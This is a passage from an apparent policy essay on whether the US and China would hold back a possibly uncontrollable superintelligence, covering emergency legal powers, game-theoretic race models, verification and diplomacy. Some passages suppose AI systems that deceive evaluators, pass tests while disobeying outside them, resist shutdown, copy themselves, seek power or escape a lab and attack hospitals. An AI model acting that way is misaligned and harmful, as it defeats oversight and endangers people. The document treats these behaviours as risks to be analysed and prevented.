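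The president can ask the lab to pause, and this lab would probably agree, since it raised the alarm. But its chief executive will want to know whether competitors will pause too, and the president has no clear power to make them. Telling competitors why they should pause would reveal what the lab said in confidence, and might also show them how to build the system. If the lab refuses to pause, the government's lawyers have to rely on a strained reading of one of the old statutes, and the company can sue within days. A court in California took about six months to reach a judgment on Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk.

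A less scrupulous chief executive wouldn't have called. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, so that office might hear about the model before the Pentagon did. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws also require developers to report some deception by models. However, California's law excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it.

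The July FRONTIER Act would have left a similar gap. Its text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed evaluation, so the results that frightened the head of safety might not qualify. The lab could then wait to report them in its next quarterly summary. An outside verifier with access to the lab's records might spot the problem sooner, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary after deciding that catastrophe was imminent. The secretary could then act the same day if the danger left no time for notice. Once routine testing had begun under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be in the building and might know as early as the chief executive.

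The secretary would still have to decide knowing only that the model "may be uncontrollable". The July bill asks for a material risk, which is easier to show than a certain one, but the secretary would have to justify the order if the company demanded a hearing. Frances Kelsey had an easier job with thalidomide because the manufacturer had to convince her. The secretary's provisional order would also expire after 45 days. METR's team needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the company's help, and was still unsure afterwards. To keep the model switched off for that long, the secretary would have to issue a final order, which would last another 90 days, before anyone had finished checking whether the lab's fears were justified.

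## When is it in a state's own interest to hold back?

A president with the legal power to stop a lab would still ask what rivals would do in the meantime. Analysts can use game theory to work through that question. They list the choices open to each side, put a value on every outcome, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. People who think a race to superintelligence is inevitable and people who think states can avoid one both use models like this, but they disagree mainly about what value to give each outcome.

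### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The pessimists usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised in 1950. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other talks, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. If superintelligence is like this, each state will race even though both would prefer that neither did.

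In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the race to AGI fits this description. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one gets AGI first. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and both countries lose c if either accelerates. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

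Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, so it gains 30% of the 60-point difference between A and B, or 18. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 25, neither gains by being the only one to accelerate, though each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. The cautious choice in this model is still to develop AGI at the baseline pace, so the result supports care more than it supports a halt.

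The countries might also restrain each other because each could later punish the other for cheating. But this repeated game ends once AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the steady benefits of restraint then have time to add up. Cooperation would therefore be harder to sustain if the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right.

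In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but races if it expects the other to. They base their argument on two assumptions borrowed from people who want to race, rather than on an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

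If both assumptions are true, a rival that saw the United States getting close would have a reason to attack American data centres first. A system able to defeat every other military would also be a disaster for its owner if it escaped. Escape would be more likely too, because only a very sudden leap in ability could produce such a lead, and that would leave little time to develop controls. Even an obedient system would give the few people controlling it the means to overthrow their own government.

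Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **You race** | 2 | 1 |

If your rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, because you get 10 instead of 2. If your rival races, you do better by racing, because you get 1 instead of 0. If you aren't sure what your rival will do, holding back is the better bet on these numbers as long as you think there is more than a one-in-nine chance that it will hold back too.

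That bar is very low because the table's payoff for mutual restraint is five times the payoff for winning alone. An official who is confident of controlling a superintelligence might raise the payoff for winning alone from 2 to 15, which turns the table into a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who accept both that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful and that control is doubtful.

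### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Each of two states gains W if it wins the race and loses L if the other wins. Both lose C if anyone loses control of a superintelligence, and the probability of that is p. If both states race, each is equally likely to win. If neither races, both get zero.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
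|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pC |
| **You race** | (1 − p)W − pC | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pC |

If its rival holds back, a state can expect to gain from racing only if p is below W/(W + C). With W = 10 and C = 100, that threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. A state that races can expect to gain 4.5 if the risk is 5%, but to lose 12 if the risk is 20%, in which case it should hold back.

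Suppose the rival races, the risk is 20%, and L is also 10. A state that holds back can expect to lose 28, with 8 from the rival's probable victory and 20 from the chance of catastrophe. If it races too, it can expect to lose only 20. The chance of catastrophe is the same either way, so holding back only gives up the state's chance of winning. This is true at any risk below 100%.

High risk alone therefore produces a trust dilemma. Officials who were sure that superintelligence had a one-in-five chance of escaping control would gladly hold back if they expected China to do the same, but could rationally race if they didn't. Whether a government declines to build an uncontrollable system then depends on whether it thinks somebody will stop the foreign one.

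The answer changes if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely, perhaps because each cuts corners to beat the other. If one racer creates a 20% risk and two create a 30% risk, joining the race means an expected loss of 30, against 28 for staying out, so holding back is better even if the rival goes ahead. With these payoffs, joining is worse whenever the second racer pushes the risk above 28%. Nobody knows whether a real second racer would raise it that far. A country far behind the leader probably adds little danger by trying to catch up, but one close to the leader might add a lot.

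Other researchers have found a similar pattern in different models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, only keeping pace with safety research is stable, and in the middle range both are. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

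The boundaries between those ranges vary widely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simplified game in which each player either always develops safely or always develops unsafely. Only unsafe development is stable when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and both are stable between about 52% and 92%. The 9% threshold above is much lower because C is large, whereas in the experiment's game a disaster wipes out a player's winnings but does no further harm.

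### What officials would have to believe

In the worked example, a state that trusts its rival should hold back only if C is more than (1 − p)/p times W.

| Probability of catastrophe | C must be more than |
|---|---|
| 33% | 2 times W |
| 10% | 9 times W |
| 3% | 32 times W |
| 1% | 99 times W |
| 0.01% | 9,999 times W |

Only about a quarter of the security professionals surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 10% or more. An official who put it at 3% would hold back only if they thought losing control was more than 32 times as bad as winning is good. That is easy to believe if losing control means human extinction and winning means ten years of military superiority, but much harder if losing control means a terrible accident that most countries survive and winning means never having to fear China again.

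Respondents' higher estimates of the probability of losing control don't settle whether holding back is in a state's interest, because an official can't combine the probability of an ordinary loss of control with the harm from the worst one. But a crash programme to build superintelligence would probably be more dangerous than the average scenario respondents had in mind, so some who gave low estimates might give higher ones for this game.

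### When is a moratorium the selfish choice?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that states could want a moratorium for selfish reasons. In its model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. If control is lost, both states get −C, where C can be much greater than 1.

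Their formulas can be used to calculate how large C has to be. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly well how to build superintelligence. If only one of them races, it has an 82% chance of winning. When C is below about 1.6, a race is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, which is the trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races.

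| For two equally capable states | Mutual pausing becomes stable at | Pausing beats racing regardless at |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning, little uncertainty | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

States can hold back more easily when they are less certain how to build superintelligence, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. Restraint is also easier when the winner would gain less.

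Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose C is 2 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races because cutting corners is its only real hope of winning, and it would pause only if C were above about 3.6. So a country that is comfortably ahead can have good reasons to hold back that its rival does not share.

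The result depends heavily on what pausing means. In this model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, more slowly but with no risk. Pausing can therefore be the better choice even against a racer, because the cautious state has an 18% chance of building it first and making the outcome safe. That chance disappears if nobody can build a controllable superintelligence, or if the moratorium forbids building one. A high C then leads only to a trust dilemma, as in the worked example.

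Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on their own reading of surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, which had more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. In Washington, that trend has at least partly reversed under President Trump.

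### More rivals, and more information about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. What it gets if a rival wins safely depends on the level of "enmity" between teams. At full enmity, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

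The model also depends on how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. In the table below, the range of possible ability is one and a half times the boost a team gets from dropping every precaution. The percentages are the chances of disaster calculated from the formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
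| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra rivals usually raise the risk of disaster, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The one exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If the range of ability is five times the boost from dropping precautions and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from about 3% to 1.3%.

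In this model, information about a rival can make a team less careful. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If it knew nothing, even about its own ability, it couldn't calculate how far to cut and would be more cautious. A spy who reports that the Chinese are three months behind could therefore make an American project more dangerous.

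Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a variant of their model, firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because the settings differ. Armstrong and colleagues study a race with no agreement, where each team chooses its precautions once and nobody can respond later. In that race, information about who is ahead mostly helps teams judge how much risk to take. When two sides are trying to hold back together, each needs information to notice when the other stops holding back.

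### States are not single players

All of the models about countries treat a state as one rational person. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies, and Roussel and colleagues admit that this sort of simplification leaves out a lot. For example, an American president also competes with the opposition party in an election every four years, and may favour policies that bring benefits before the next one. Roussel and colleagues leave such domestic politics for later work.

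Rivals may not distinguish between a state and its companies, which partly justifies treating them as one actor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with those of the United States as a whole. This also means that a government can't hold back just by staying out of the race itself. If a lab in California races, Beijing may conclude that the United States is racing, even if the Pentagon wants no part in the project.

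Companies also have their own reasons to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each lab counts only its own share of the harm. In the main example, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That 75% is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

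The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. If the US government wanted to hold back, it would have to impose a limit itself, and American law doesn't yet clearly give it that power.

### Shared disasters and different beliefs

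Another objection is that officials may care less about a disaster that hits every country than about a defeat that hits only their own. A general whose job is to compare his country with its rivals might count the shared disaster as a tie. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

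Katzke and Futerman reply that a purely selfish state should still care, since no nation survives human extinction. But they concede that the state might race anyway. In their example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping. It also thinks that if the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so racing looks safer. Their solution is to make the rival's project less likely. If an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the same selfish reasoning would favour holding back.

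The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and they list this among their model's limitations. Suppose that in the worked example one government puts p at 3% and the other at 20%. The first expects to gain 6.7 by racing alone, so it races whatever the other does. The second thinks racing is too dangerous, but it now expects to lose 28 by staying out and 20 by joining in, so it races too. The more optimistic government has in effect decided for both, which is a case of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

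Abraham and colleagues recommend that the United States and China share information until they have a common understanding of the risks. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests starting with the locations of major data centres and updates on what companies' unreleased models can do. This is sensible, but even METR's review of a cooperative company left the experts unsure what the evidence meant, and Chinese and American officials would begin with far less goodwill.

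### How good does verification have to be?

In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat if it believes the other is complying, so inspections mainly have to reassure each side. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which they adapted from their paper, adds that the more states fear a race, the weaker the verification they will tolerate.

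The worked example partly supports this. With W and L at 10 and C at 100, a state that puts the risk at 30% should hold back if it is at least 23% confident that its rival will too. At a 20% risk it needs 40% confidence, and at a 10% risk it needs 90%. Imperfect inspections are therefore enough for very worried governments, but moderately worried governments would need nearly perfect ones.

Katzke and Futerman cite work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance often sees military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for arms control, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot and because neither economy depends on it yet. A treaty could keep inspectors away from computers doing military work by housing those computers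 in separate buildings from the ones being inspected.

This argument was more convincing when Katzke and Futerman wrote it. The companies closest to superintelligence are improving general-purpose models that they sell to millions of customers, including armed forces, so there may be no separate superintelligence project for inspectors to find. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or methods for training a model across many sites, would also make a secret project easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses part of this problem by examining how governments could monitor the research itself. Inspectors could watch the computing power that researchers need to test ideas and the few people who can now advance the frontier, but watching those people will become less useful as AI takes over the research.

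An agreement may survive even if each side is tempted to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. With these payoffs, inspectors deter cheating if they have more than a 32% chance of catching it in time for the other side to respond, because cheating then has a lower expected value than complying. At that threshold, though, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

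Gan also finds that a pause gets harder to police as it goes on. In the main example, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. But both sides keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the second year, a secret project could catch up in less than six months, even though neither side's AI has officially improved. Inspectors would have to detect the project faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement can't get started.

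The dates depend on invented payoffs, and the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating for the whole three-year pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. The underlying problem is still real, and it suggests governments should limit the number of chips as well as how companies use them. If computing power stopped growing, a secret project started in the third year would take as long to catch up as one started on the first day.

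## Would rivalry with China override the objection?

A president could accept that a superintelligence might escape control and still approve building one. The president might believe that China could build it first and use it to dominate everyone else, that China might continue even if the United States stopped, or that American engineers might be able to control a system that their rivals could not. Any of these beliefs would give the president a reason to go ahead, though each could be false.

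### What Washington says about the race

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which sounds more like superintelligence. Its recommendation covered contracts and scarce supplies for AI companies, but not what to do if such a system disobeyed. Critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that Beijing was trying to build AGI. Congress does not appear to have funded the programme.

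The Trump administration talks in much the same way. In the foreword to his 2025 AI plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative, and he has since said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies have encouraged this. After the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist wrote to the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked it to cut regulation, according to TIME.

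The US government's actions have been less consistent than its language. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under some conditions. A government that was sure it would be subjugated if it came second would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips it needs to catch up. If the president is willing to bargain over chips, he might also be willing to bargain over the pace of AI development.

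Public opinion on AI weapons shifts when a rival is involved. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI, surveyed 3,128 adults about AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 39% supported developing them and 48% were opposed. Support rose to 53% if another country was thought to be building them, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%.

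That is a large change for one extra clause in a question, but support rose by only 14 points, so most of the 61% who had at first opposed the weapons or had no opinion still didn't support them. The poll also concerned weapons that people can presumably control. A rival's drones are a good reason to have drones, but building a second uncontrollable superintelligence doesn't make the rival's any safer. In polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. As they describe it, that question didn't mention China, so neither poll shows what Americans would want if they thought China was about to build an uncontrollable system.

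### Faith in one's own side

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger of losing control as an argument for racing. In June 2024 he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the country in front could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, which a country level with its rival could not do without falling behind.

This makes sense if the lead is long enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A president could therefore halt work for three months and probably still be ahead. But nobody knows whether learning to control a superintelligence would take three months or thirty years. If nobody had learned how by the end of the three months, the president would face the same choice with a smaller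 lead.

The US government would also have to want to give up some of its lead over China for the sake of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, while the current administration has shown little concern for alignment. It cites a September 2026 New York Times headline in which Trump says that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. Dean Ball told TIME in 2025 that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen".

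So most of these officials don't think they are risking loss of control to beat China. This leaves some hope, because evidence could still convince them of the danger. But an official who takes the danger seriously may still want to race. Jake Sullivan, who did take it seriously, told TIME that he saw no contradiction between AI safety and "vigorous efforts to win the race".

### What Chinese officials say about control

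Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under human control more readily than American leaders do. At the Washington summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). At Davos in January 2025, Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver needs working brakes before stepping on the accelerator.

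Some Chinese guidance is more specific. In 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards warned in an AI safety framework that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. A revision a year later made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. No American federal document of comparable standing is as blunt.

However, the framework is only guidance, and the binding rules mostly cover what the public sees. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion, and regulators care mainly about political content. A Chinese lab could obey these rules and still train an uncontrollable model in its own data centre.

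Beijing could stop that lab more easily than Washington could. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before. If the Communist Party decided that a model threatened its rule, the need for a legal basis would not delay it for long.

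In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to artificial superintelligence, backed by over $53 billion of investment. The party has shown that it can stop Alibaba, but it has not stopped this plan. Perhaps it doubts that Wu can deliver, or perhaps it believes him and isn't worried. Alibaba planned to spread the money over three years and across its whole AI and cloud business, while the largest American technology firms spent more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so Wu has a reason to talk about superintelligence whether or not he knows how to build it.

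Chinese military writers disagree about military AI. In 2017 the American analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese officers who expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University later reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found many defence experts worried that military AI would be unreliable or would escalate a crisis. In 2025 the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, argued that AI should remain a tool guided by human judgment. As in the American debate about autonomous weapons, officers who want controllable weapons have said little about what a company should be allowed to train.

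### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. The paper finds no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and it finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology firms, which the paper compares to earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign threats while having privileged access to the facts.

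Others see China as a competitor moving at full speed. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited Wu's announcement when it argued that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Stanford's AI Index, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard also shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to less than 2% in February 2025.

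These two camps are partly talking about different races. Chinese companies are plainly trying to match American models, but they can do that without their government having decided to build superintelligence. Followers can read published methods, and American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying from their models. Overtaking the leader would take more original research and far more computing power, which American chip controls make harder to get. China's apparent restraint may therefore reflect a shortage of chips as much as a choice, and it might not last if the shortage ended.

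Public silence is also weak evidence of what a secretive state is doing. Biopreparat hid a huge Soviet biological weapons programme for 17 years, in breach of a treaty the Soviet government had signed. A secret superintelligence project would be harder to hide than a germ factory because satellites can see the data centres it would need, but its purpose would be much easier to disguise.

The most likely reading of the available evidence is that the Chinese state wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces, that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, and that the leadership has not made up its mind about superintelligence. American officials should find that somewhat reassuring. American behaviour could also influence the decision, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if Washington keeps insisting that a race is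 under way.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has pursued an arms race based on a false belief about its rival at least twice. The Manhattan Project began because refugee scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. In November 1944 an American intelligence team called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Goudsmit recalled telling an officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

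The project carried on, and the first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit for that reason. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, many said they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan.

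Good intelligence corrected the belief but hardly affected the policy. By late 1944 the United States had a second enemy to defeat and a likely third in the Soviet Union, and it had already spent a fortune on the project's factories. Frontier AI development depends even less on a foreign rival. If the CIA proved that China had no interest in superintelligence, American companies would still have customers and investors to satisfy and one another to compete with.

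Belief in a missile gap lasted longer. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Senator John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he would not reveal what they showed.

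American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The government soon said publicly that the United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal.

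Photographs settled the argument because a missile launcher is a large object that does one thing. Satellite photographs can reveal a data centre, but not what model is being trained there or why. Better information might not be enough either. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A false belief about a Chinese superintelligence project could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, and this time Chinese and American companies both have reasons to boast.

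The belief that the winner could control a superintelligence is even harder to correct. Goudsmit could look for uranium and the satellites could look for launchers, but spying on China can't reveal whether an American model will obey Americans. That requires testing the model, which may recognise the tests and pass them even if it would disobey outside them.

### What the two governments have agreed

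In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required neither government to give anything up and included no inspections, but it showed that the two could state a shared limit on AI while competing over almost everything else. Their officials had held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva six months earlier, which did not lead to regular talks.

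The subject returned under Trump, when a May 2026 summit in Beijing produced an agreement to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On that view, a comfortable American lead makes talks easier, so the narrowing gap could make them harder.

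On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline.

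The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both Trump and the Chinese government's account, which calls the same agreement an AI dialogue. The two presidents did not agree to limit superintelligence in the usual sense. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down over fears about control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

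The security agencies are not visibly in charge of these talks. China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries. That may be sensible, because trade officials meet often and have things to offer each other. But if Tegmark is right that armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reason to prevent an uncontrollable system, we might expect them to show more interest in the only official talks about one.

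In November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would let both sides share methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that their interests "will not always coincide" and made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). As of 17 November, the next talks were still due that month, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. By early December, it seems no one had publicly reported that the talks took place. China says it is in contact with the United States about another possible summit.

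If an agent escaped from a lab in Shanghai and began breaking into American hospitals, a hotline could stop Washington from mistaking the accident for an attack, but it would not stop the lab from training the agent.

### When would rivalry win?

If a lab told the president next month that its new model might be uncontrollable, rivalry with China would probably override the objection. The officials in charge mostly doubt the danger, China is only months behind, and neither government could tell whether the other had stopped. The result would be more testing, tighter security, and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

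The president might decide differently if both governments saw the same evidence. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab each built a model that resisted shutdown, and each government's own testers reproduced the result. The president could then expect China to hold back out of self-interest rather than goodwill, since even the most hawkish officials in Washington accept that the Communist Party wants to stay in power. One frightening incident in California would be much less persuasive, because Beijing might suspect a trick and Washington might blame a careless company.

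The safety of an American pause also depends on the length of the lead. With a two-year lead, a president could stop for six months without trusting anyone. With a seven-month lead, the same pause would use up nearly all of it. Chip controls lengthen the lead, which makes an American pause safer, but they also convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep China down, which makes a joint pause harder. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe, and officials can't escape it by leaving the controls out of talks.

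Restraint is also more likely when it requires governments to give up little. Both could require human supervision of AI that designs other AI, for example, while their companies kept selling today's products. They could share methods for keeping models under control even without a treaty, since neither wants the other's system to escape. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared information about its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because making a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful, whereas a lock does not improve a bomb. A general could reasonably object to giving China a method that made its military AI more effective, and the president would have to decide whether sharing the method was worse than leaving China without it.

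## Would states sabotage a dangerous project abroad?

A president who doesn't trust Beijing to pause could sabotage the Chinese project instead. This requires no treaty or goodwill, and spy agencies have sabotaged nuclear programmes for decades. Of the four things Tegmark expects security officials to do, sabotage is the closest to their ordinary work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

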